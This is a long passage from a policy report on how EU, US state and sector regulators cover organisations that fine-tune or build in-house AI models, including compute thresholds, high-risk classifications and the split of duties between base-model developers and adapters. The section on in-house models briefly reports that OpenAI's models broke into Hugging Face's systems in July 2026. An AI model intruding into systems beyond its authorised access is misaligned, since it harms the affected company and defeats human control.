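Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A frontier lab has to tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. But an insurer that calculates that it is below the one-third threshold doesn't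 have to tell anyone, so an arithmetic mistake could easily go unnoticed.

### Models that never leave the building

The rules apply to a general-purpose model only once its provider has placed it on the market. The Commission interprets "placed on the market" to include use in an internal process that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights. A model that helps decide insurance claims would probably meet both conditions, but one that tidies up staff meeting minutes would probably meet neither.

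"Putting into service" is a separate term that applies to AI systems, not to models by themselves. A system is a model together with the interface and other parts that let people use it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, explains that an organisation can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use. The distinction between models and systems makes little practical difference here. Under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect anyone's rights.

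Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, still calls the treatment of internal models an open question. He identifies an exemption for systems that an organisation develops and uses solely for scientific research. A hospital in the EU with a research model like Foresight might rely on this exemption, but probably not once doctors use the model to treat patients. Government departments may have another argument, since the Act's definition of making a model available refers to "a commercial activity".

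Most of this debate concerns frontier labs. Andrš (2026) addressed it in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI had reported that a model it used only internally played the broadest confirmed role. Andrš warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. For a hospital or insurer, though, the compute test will usually determine whether the law applies before in-house use becomes relevant.

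### California and New York

Both US state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's line for systemic risk. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which are broadly trained, adaptable models above that threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

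New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to copy California's definition almost word for word, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amendment removed a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. It also removed a clause on distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. That clause could have covered a hospital that distilled a frontier model into a small one. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

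Neither law makes clear whether the base model's compute counts towards a fine-tuner's total. The New York wording, reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, counts compute from the original training run and from modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a hospital that briefly fine-tuned a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have trained a frontier model, or that the hospital would count only its own compute. California's definition of a frontier developer seems to favour the second reading, because it refers to the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only use, host or build applications on other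 developers' models are outside the New York law, but its list doesn't mention fine-tuning.

Both readings give the same answer for the insurer in the example, because its fine-tuning and the original training together come to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. The choice of reading would matter to an organisation that fine-tuned one of the largest models, most likely through the developer's own service. Analysts thought that only a few models had reached 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), but that number has presumably grown.

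| Test | Threshold (FLOP) | The insurer's total (FLOP) | How far below |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 7.6 × 10²¹ | About 280 times |
| EU, original compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 4.4 times |
| EU, original compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.6 × 10²¹ | About 440 times |
| California and New York, own compute only | 10²⁶ | 7.6 × 10²¹ | About 13,000 times |
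| California and New York, base model included | 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 16 times |

California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A national insurer would easily exceed that threshold, but the duties apply only if it has also trained a frontier model. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists California's main duties, including publishing a safety framework, reporting on each new model before third parties get it, and sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

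These duties wouldn't suit most in-house models anyway. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that catastrophic risk means, among other things, contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. A model that wrongly denies insurance claims one at a time could hurt many people without anyone treating it as a catastrophic risk.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included a separate threshold for fine-tuning. It would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. The insurer's fine-tuning would have fallen below that threshold by a factor of about 4,000.

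### Are the thresholds too high?

High compute thresholds keep the number of regulated firms small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so rules based on compute would burden very few people. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that duties should match the risk and that organisations should have the resources to meet them. A builder can also easily check whether it exceeds a threshold by estimating its compute from the size of the model and the dataset, or from how long its chips ran, even before anyone has agreed on how to measure risk.

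Critics doubt that compute is a good measure of risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who considers the link between the two "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". A typical fine-tuning run also uses less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model, far below the EU's threshold of one-third. Developers can also make a model more capable without further training, by letting it do more computing for each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that none attaches duties to inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it.

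The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg cite evidence of "emergent misalignment", in which even minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour substantially and unexpectedly. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, they give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If only the original developer had duties, nobody would have to assess the result, because that developer didn't make the change and may not know about it.

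The critics are right about in-house models, but a lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem. If two insurers both follow the example above and only one has a history of unfair refusals, both runs still take 7.6 × 10²¹ operations. A threshold low enough to cover the unfair model would also cover the other insurer's model and a great many harmless ones, so the overseer still wouldn't know which to examine. Compute is more useful for finding the few models whose general capabilities might be dangerous, which is what lawmakers introduced it for. Even for that purpose, the EU's numbers may change, since the Commission's priorities for 2026 include a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

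### Other ways to decide who is covered

Lawmakers could base coverage on a model's capability or risk rather than on training compute. The EU already does this to some extent, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. This is practical for a few dozen prominent models, but with thousands of in-house models, someone would have to test each one before knowing whether the law applied.

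Rules could also depend on the organisation instead of the model. The $500 million revenue test is a limited version of this, and a broader one could cover every insurer or hospital group above a certain size that changes a model's weights. Size is easy to check, and many of these organisations already have a regulator. But an insurer that uses its model to summarise meetings would have the same duties as one that uses it to refuse claims, unless the rule also considered how the model is used.

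Hacker and Holweg propose to keep the one-third rule and add a second test, which they call "compute and consequence scanning". Modifiers above the one-third threshold would still count as providers, while those below it would have to rank possible failures by how severe, likely and hard to detect they are, using a method from engineering. If this reveals a major risk, the modifier becomes a provider regardless of how much compute it used. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass, but fine-tuning a car or housing insurance model on skewed demographic data might not, because the model could learn to discriminate. The scan also covers changes that involve no training. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would usually be fine, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency would not.

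They would also make an organisation a provider if it put its own name on a general-purpose model, even if only staff used it. An insurer in the EU that named an adapted model after itself, as Travelers did with TravelersLLM, would then count as a provider, but could avoid this by choosing a name unconnected with the company. The argument extends the Act's rule for high-risk systems, and the Commission hasn't adopted that extension for in-house models.

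The other part of Hacker and Holweg's proposal is "federated compliance", in which the original developer and the modifier share the work. The developer tests the base model on standard benchmarks, and the modifier tests its version in the setting where people will use it. The two parties keep a copy of the base model so that, after a harmful answer, they can put the same question to both versions and see whether the modification caused it. Hacker and Holweg also want a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which would supply much of the list of builders that overseers now lack. Smaller firms would get simpler procedures but remain liable for harm.

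This approach suits in-house models better than compute alone, but it depends on builders assessing themselves honestly. An insurer that found a major risk in its own model would take on extra duties, and "major" is vague enough that the insurer could easily conclude there is none. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that the legal basis is also uncertain, and only the Court of Justice could settle it.

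Provider status may also be the wrong remedy. Unless the risk was systemic, the insurer with the unfair claims model would only have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. None of these duties would require its decisions to be fair. Hacker and Holweg accept a similar limit for a maintenance assistant that endangers workers by retrieving outdated manuals. They would leave that case to liability law and, where applicable, the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which depend on what an organisation uses the AI for.

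## Checking which sector rules apply

Inspectors were overseeing hospitals, insurers and logistics firms long before these organisations had AI models. The laws they enforce mostly apply to an activity, such as treating a patient or refusing a claim, so they can cover a fine-tuned model far below every compute threshold. For each model, an overseer has to find out which decisions the model affects, who already supervises those decisions and what that supervisor can demand.

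An in-house model usually falls under several older laws rather than the frontier laws. None of these older laws was written for such models, and the gaps between them can be surprising. Some are less strict with an organisation that builds a tool for itself than with a company that sells the same tool.

### The EU's high-risk uses

The AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for a system to qualify. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU safety laws and needs an assessment by an outside body. The law firm William Fry lists medical devices, toys and radio equipment among these products. The second is to have a use that appears in Annex III of the Act.

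| Area | Uses on the list | Related uses that aren't on it |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Triage of emergency patients; ranking emergency calls | Writing clinical notes; planning beds |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance | Car and home insurance; private insurers' claims decisions |
| Worker management | Hiring, promotion and dismissal; assigning tasks by behaviour or personal traits; monitoring performance | Assigning deliveries by distance or vehicle size |
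| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and critical digital infrastructure | Freight routing; warehouse stock |
| Public services | Deciding who gets essential benefits and services, or loses them | Answering general enquiries |

The list leaves out the insurer from the previous section, whose model helps decide claims. A car insurer could automate every refusal without its system being classed as high-risk. EU data protection law would still give its customers some protection, because it restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people.

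The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act also applies to providers "putting into service" AI systems, which includes in-house use. A hospital that builds its own emergency triage system would therefore have a provider's duties as well as a user's. It would have to manage risks, check the training data, keep technical documents and logs, arrange human oversight and test accuracy. The national authority could demand the documents and order the hospital to correct or withdraw the system. For companies, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

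Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as described by the provider. To keep providers from using that description to avoid the rules, the Commission treats high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude them. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's own examples encourage it. An insurer that gives every department an "assistant for all tasks" could therefore have a high-risk system if the personnel department can plausibly use it to rank job applicants.

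Dividing a system into smaller parts doesn't help either, because the guidelines treat connected systems as a whole, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Systems on the list are exempt if they don't materially influence decisions, such as one that only sorts incoming documents, but a system that profiles people is never exempt. A provider that relies on the exemption has to write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, which could also help an overseer find builders.

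The guidelines aren't binding, although Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, expects national authorities to follow them. The larger problem for an overseer is that providers classify their own systems. Customers and rivals can read a commercial product's marketing and complain if the seller has chosen the wrong category. In-house models aren't marketed, so most of the people who could object work for the organisation that chose the category.

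### The delay until December 2027

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up their authorities. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have started.

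For some models the delay could be permanent. The rules cover a system already in service on the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppose a life insurer starts using a pricing model in November 2027 and a rival starts using an identical one in January 2028. The rival has all the duties from its first day, while the first insurer may never have them if it leaves the design alone. Few insurers would leave a pricing model untouched for years, but it isn't clear whether yearly retraining on new data counts as a significant change. However, high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age.

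The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power to supervise a system if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions for sectors that already have their own supervision. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Office's clarified powers include remote and on-site inspections. Most organizations that fine-tune a model don't become the provider of the modified model, so national authorities still supervise their systems. An insurer's pricing model would normally fall under the country's financial supervisor, which already knows the company.

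### Hospitals that make their own devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must work with medical information but not analyse images or signals, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

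A model that suggests a drug and shows the relevant guideline might meet these conditions. One that reads X-rays can't, and one that raises an urgent sepsis alarm without explanation probably can't either. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation somewhat, for example, for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. This test is hard to apply to language models because they can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how they produced the answer, so a doctor who reviews the explanation may not have reviewed the basis for the recommendation.

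Even when a hospital's model is a device, it is unclear whether the FDA would treat the hospital as a manufacturer. Federal law exempts licensed practitioners from registering with the agency if they make devices solely for their own practice, and the usual duty to seek clearance before marketing a device applies to those who must register. The FDA's guidance on software extends this treatment to a doctor who shares an app with colleagues in a group practice. It doesn't settle whether the same treatment applies to a system with twenty hospitals that builds one model for thousands of doctors. The FDA has regulated hospitals as manufacturers before. In 2000 it decided that hospitals reprocessing single-use devices, such as catheters, had to meet the same requirements as commercial reprocessors. It doesn't appear to have taken a similar step with AI that hospitals build for their own use.

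A 2025 court ruling may make the FDA more reluctant to do so. Many laboratories design tests that only they perform, known as laboratory-developed tests. The FDA had long said these were devices but had mostly chosen not to regulate them, and in May 2024 it issued a rule to end that policy. The American Clinical Laboratory Association and others sued. On 31 March 2025 a federal court in eastern Texas struck the rule down, holding that the tests were professional services, not devices, and that Congress had set up a separate system for overseeing laboratories. The FDA didn't appeal.

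A hospital could make much the same argument about a model that its staff build and use for its own patients and that it doesn't sell, but its case would be weaker than the laboratories'. Congress removed certain software from the definition of a device, which implies that other software is in it. Federal inspectors also check laboratories under the separate system, while no agency inspects hospitals' AI in the same way. And one trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. The ruling would probably discourage the FDA from starting a dispute with hospitals, but it doesn't show that the agency would lose.

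A 2024 federal civil rights rule requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the decision-support tools they use, including tools they built. The rule is about discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, so a model that gave equally bad advice to everyone could comply.

The EU has an explicit exemption for devices that hospitals make themselves. Under Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation, a health institution can make and use a device without the usual certification if it meets several conditions:

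- The device must satisfy the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and the institution must have a suitable quality management system.
- The institution must justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the right level of performance.
- It must not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It must publish a declaration identifying the device, review experience from clinical use and correct faults.

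The authorities can ask for the justification, inspect the institution and restrict particular types of device. The published declarations could also help an overseer build the missing list of models. The ban on transfers matters for hospital groups because two hospitals with the same owner are often separate legal entities. If one shared its fine-tuned model with the other, the exemption would no longer apply.

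The exemption in Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation also affects whether a model counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually high-risk because it needs an outside assessment before a company can sell it. A hospital using the exemption doesn't need that assessment, so the same model seems to be high-risk if a vendor sells it but not if a hospital builds it, unless its use is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, as emergency triage is. The hospital still has to meet the regulation's safety requirements, but lawmakers wrote those for devices in general, not for AI that learns from data.

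### What banks had to do, and what changed in 2026

Banks are a useful comparison because their in-house models have been supervised the longest. They had been modeling credit and market risk for decades when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance in 2011. Under the guidance, banks were to keep an inventory of their models, have independent people test them and compare predictions with what happened. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated this guidance as if it were law.

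Bank regulators replaced their earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps many of the same ideas. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them and have enough influence to get them fixed. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, or limit its use if they urgently need it sooner. They should also validate vendors' models, even if the vendor keeps the code secret, and consider the combined risk from models that rely on the same data or assumptions. The advice on combined risk would suit a company running a dozen models fine-tuned from one version of Qwen.

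The banking agencies' guidance doesn't formally apply to generative AI or agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as answer questions). A footnote excludes both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical credit model but leaves a language model the bank has fine-tuned to its general risk management. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it can matter to smaller banks with many complex models. They don't enforce it, so a bank won't face criticism solely for ignoring it.

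The agencies kept their power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" caused by poor management of models, but that power may now be harder to use. In August the OCC (2026) announced a joint final rule on such practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices examiners send to banks, as part of an effort to focus on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

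In April the agencies also promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said this would happen "in the near future", but the request doesn't appear to have come out by early December. On 4 November the OCC filled part of the gap by itself with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call AI.

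In its supervisory framework for banks, the OCC (2026) suggests judging an AI system's risk by what would happen if it failed, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. It gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. These criteria are a much better way to sort in-house models than training compute. But Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations for banks.

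Examiners can ask difficult questions even without binding standards. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks used Chinese-developed technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own set of questions, document requests and risk tiers in September, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Hospitals have nothing quite like bank examination. A bank examiner visits regularly, has a right to see internal records and can ask about a model without first proving that it meets a legal definition.

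### Insurers and the NAIC

In the United States, the states supervise most insurance. Their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. A model bulletin is a template that takes effect in a state only when that state issues its own version, and about half the states had done so by late 2025.

The bulletin reminds insurers that existing laws, including those on unfair discrimination and unfair claims practices, apply to decisions that AI makes or supports. It doesn't create new prohibitions. Insurers should have a written programme for governing the AI systems they build or buy. During an examination or investigation, the regulator can ask for that programme and for evidence about particular models, such as training data, test results and records of changes. The NAIC has been piloting a common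 set of questions for these examinations.

State laws on unfair claims handling cover the claims model that the EU's list leaves out. They often require the regulator to show that the insurer did something repeatedly, as a general business practice. That should be easier to show with a model than with a hundred claims handlers, because a model trained to score claims from one neighbourhood as suspicious may do so in every file. A regulator that proves the practice can usually fine the insurer, order it to stop and, in serious cases, suspend its licence. But the pattern is hard to notice, since each customer sees only one refusal.

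The NAIC is also working on rules for models and data that insurers get from outside suppliers. In March it was developing a registry that would show regulators which vendors supply insurers but wouldn't license them, according to Alston & Bird (2026). By August a working group was considering a broader framework for models used to price and underwrite property and casualty insurance, such as car and home policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that vendors might have to document a model's purpose, assumptions, limits and performance. Regulators could also ask for fairness tests and logs of changes. Insurers would remain responsible for validating and monitoring what they bought.

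As proposed, this framework would do little about in-house models. It covers pricing and underwriting, so the claims model would be outside it even if a vendor had supplied it. It also relies on a vendor. An insurer that downloads Kimi and fine-tunes it has no supplier to ask for a change log, and the Chinese developer may not know the insurer exists. The NAIC could treat developers of free base models as third parties, but it would have trouble getting documents from a company that sells nothing to American insurers. Stricter rules for vendors could also encourage insurers to build models themselves. The bulletin would still apply to those models, but regulators would lose the vendor as a source of evidence.

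Health insurance shows how one model can be regulated by several authorities. A large insurer may sell its own policies, run private Medicare plans for the federal government and process claims for employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves. State regulators supervise the insurer's own policies. The federal agency that runs Medicare supervises the Medicare plans. In 2024 it told them that an algorithm can help with coverage decisions, but each decision must reflect the individual patient's circumstances. The employers' plans, which cover most Americans who get health insurance through work, fall under federal employee-benefits law, and states largely cannot regulate them. If the insurer used one claims model for all of these plans, a state examiner who found a fault could require changes for only some of the affected patients.

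In August 2025, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion on insurers' use of AI systems that the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk. The opinion explains how existing insurance law on governance and fair treatment applies to these systems. It adds no new legal duties, but it may matter more than the Act for claims models.

### Logistics has three sets of rules

Logistics has no general regulator comparable to an insurance commissioner. An overseer has to sort a logistics company's models under vehicle safety, labour and infrastructure law, and some models fall under none of these.

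The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for new vehicles and can order manufacturers to recall them. It has less power over a haulier that installs its own driving software in trucks it already owns. The federal ban on disabling required safety equipment applies to manufacturers, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses, but generally not to owners. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration regulates the hauliers themselves. It can inspect trucks and records and order an unsafe company off the road. One of its rules forbids hauliers from scheduling runs that a driver could complete in time only by speeding. The rule applies whether a dispatcher or a model wrote the schedule, so the agency could act against a haulier whose routing model produces such schedules without any AI law.

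The AI Act mostly doesn't apply directly to products covered by certain EU laws, including vehicle law. The 2026 amendment added machinery, which includes many warehouse robots, to this group. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". Software that only improves performance or efficiency no longer counts, although Orrick notes that a system whose failure would endanger people still does. A model that finds shorter routes for warehouse robots would probably be exempt, but not if the robots also relied on it to avoid workers.

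Labour law covers the use of models to manage workers. AI that companies in the EU use to monitor warehouse staff, or to assign them tasks based on their behaviour, will count as high-risk from December 2027. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, adds rights for people who work through apps, including many couriers. For example, a human must make any decision to close a courier's account. The directive gives ordinary warehouse employees less protection.

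The United States has no federal law on warehouse quotas, but California and New York do. Employers there must tell workers their quotas and can't set quotas that prevent them from taking breaks. State inspectors can check a quota without understanding the model that produced it. That makes the laws easier to enforce, but an inspector might not find out why two workers got different quotas.

Infrastructure law covers only part of logistics. The AI Act's infrastructure list includes safety components used in managing road traffic, but not freight networks, ports or warehouses as such. EU cybersecurity law covers many transport and courier companies and requires them to manage risks to their computer systems and networks. This helps protect against hackers, but it doesn't stop a secure model from sending the wrong goods to the wrong place.

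Suppose a distributor's in-house model decides which pharmacies get medicines first during a shortage, and it learned from past sales to favour large chains. It doesn't drive a vehicle, manage workers or control a power grid. A drug regulator may have rules about how the distributor stores and tracks medicines, but probably not about how the model ranks pharmacies. A small pharmacy might be able to sue for breach of contract over a missed delivery. Its patients have no contract with the distributor, and nobody has a clear duty to inspect the model before they go without medicine.

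### Governments that supervise themselves

The main rules for US federal agencies come from OMB, the office that also collects their AI inventories. Its memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. These requirements apply whether the agency built the system or bought it. Agencies had a year to comply and were then supposed to stop using any high-impact system that didn't meet the requirements.

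On paper, these requirements are stricter than any that apply to most private in-house models in the United States. But each agency decides whether its own use is high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements if they would increase risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The officer must report waivers to OMB. OMB can press an agency through its budget and management, but can't fine it or revoke a licence. OMB is also part of the president's office, so it shares the government's interest in adopting AI quickly. Most high-impact entries for 2025 are missing risk information, which suggests that agencies don't always follow direct instructions from OMB.

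The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So if an EU border agency fine-tuned a model to find terrorists and then used it to rank ordinary visa applications, the second use would bring the model under the Act. An outside overseer would have trouble discovering the second use, because the secrecy that protects the first would probably hide it too.

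The EU separates the supervisor from the user somewhat better. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent body, oversees AI systems that the EU's own institutions use. Under the 2026 amendment, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can get a system's documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or user if necessary. But each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, and older systems used by those authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

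Auditors and courts are more independent of the agencies they check. GAO can examine a federal agency's AI and embarrass the agency in public, but it can't order changes. Courts can, and in 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to identify possible welfare fraud, because the law behind it didn't adequately protect privacy. Campaign groups brought that case after learning about the system. People can't challenge a model they haven't heard of, and the Foresight project shows that even doctors' representatives may not know what a public body is doing with their records.

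### Regulators, powers and gaps

| Sector | Regulator | What brings a model under its rules | Main powers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, US | FDA; federal civil rights office | Diagnosis or treatment; decision support at a hospital with federal funding | Clearance and recalls; discrimination investigations | Unclear whether a hospital that builds for itself is a manufacturer |
| Hospitals, EU | National device and AI authorities | Medical purpose; emergency triage | Inspect, request justification, restrict use | In-house devices escape outside assessment and apparently most high-risk duties |
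| Banks, US | Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC and state agencies | Any activity that affects the bank's safety or legal compliance | Regular examinations, formal criticism, orders | SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI and isn't enforceable |
| Insurers, US | State insurance departments | Decisions about customers, including claims | Examinations, fines, orders, loss of licence | Self-funded employer plans; the bulletin has force only where states issue it |
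| Insurers, EU | National financial supervisors | Life and health pricing under the AI Act; general insurance law for other uses | Demand documents, order corrections, impose fines | Private claims decisions aren't on the high-risk list |
| Logistics | Separate vehicle, labour and infrastructure authorities | A vehicle, a worker or a listed infrastructure use | Recalls, inspections, orders to stop operating | Models that decide who gets which goods, and when |
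| Government, US | OMB, with GAO and the courts as outside checks | A significant effect on rights or safety | Instructions and budget pressure; audits; court orders | Agencies classify their own uses and grant their own waivers; national security |
| Government, EU | National authorities; European Data Protection Supervisor for EU bodies | A use on the high-risk list | Demand documents, order corrections | Older systems have until 2030; fines depend on the member state; national security |

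## Dividing safety duties between the base-model developer and the organisation that adapts it

Most sector rules apply to the organisation that uses a model. A hospital is responsible for its triage tool, and an insurer for the claims it refuses, whoever trained the base model. But the hospital didn't choose the base model's training data or decide which requests the model would refuse, and sometimes only the base model's developer can fix a fault that began in that model.

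Overseers of frontier labs rarely have to divide safety duties between organisations, because one company often trains the model, tests it and runs the product. This can make accountability clearer but limits what outsiders can see, according to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a report on a workshop that the nonprofit held with GitHub in April 2024. When several organisations share the work, a safety task can end up with no one responsible for it. The workshop report gives the model provider the main responsibility for filtering training data and testing for safety, with the adapter in a supporting role. This makes sense for dangerous knowledge about weapons, but for an insurer's claims model the insurer should lead and the provider should support, since only the insurer has the files that would show whether the model treats customers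 fairly.

### Three options for lawmakers

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches, which could be combined. Lawmakers could regulate downstream developers directly, make upstream developers limit the risks of modification, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law (the law on compensation for harm).

Under direct regulation, a downstream developer might have to register, update the base model's documentation, test the modified version, repair any safeguards it had weakened and report incidents. If a hospital made a dangerous change, a regulator could then act directly against it instead of going through the upstream developer. Careful organisations would know their legal duties. Registration by itself would also give regulators part of the list they now lack of organisations building models.

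The main objection is that such rules could cover many organisations. The number using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs are hardest for small companies to bear, and some might give up or ignore the rules. If everyone had to write a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting), there might not be enough experts to write them or officials to read them. A downstream developer may also know too little about the base model to recognise a risk.

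The objection about cost is weaker for established organisations than for start-ups. A national insurer already has compliance staff and is examined by a regulator, and the survey figures for US hospitals suggested at most a few hundred separate builders. The lack of information is a more serious problem, because a large hospital group knows no more about the base model's training data than a small one.

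The second approach would place the duties on upstream developers instead of hospitals and insurers. Developers would have to study how others might modify their models, monitor fine-tuning, vet customers, restrict some changes and leave a safety margin for the changes they allow. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, and several labs already do some of these things. But a regulator might have no power over a hospital that made a harmful change anyway. A lab could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules forbid the parent company from doing. Cautious labs might ban useful modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove compliance. Above all, many of these duties are impractical for open-weight models, so they would have little effect on an insurer that had downloaded Kimi.

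Guidance and tort law avoid these problems by requiring less. Governments can issue guidance without passing a law and use it to test requirements before making them compulsory. Downstream developers could cite it when they ask a lab for information. Tort law can deal with harms that no lawmaker foresaw, and it applies only after someone has been harmed. However, nobody has to follow guidance, and tort law develops slowly. An injured person may also be unable to show how a model works or that its developer was careless.

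### The recommendation and its gaps

Williams and colleagues want governments to issue guidance now for both upstream and downstream developers. They also want any regulation of upstream developers to require them to plan for modifications. Governments would impose duties on a small subset of downstream developers later if harms from modified models continued. Evidence of such harms was thin in 2025, when the paper called verified cases "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the damage.

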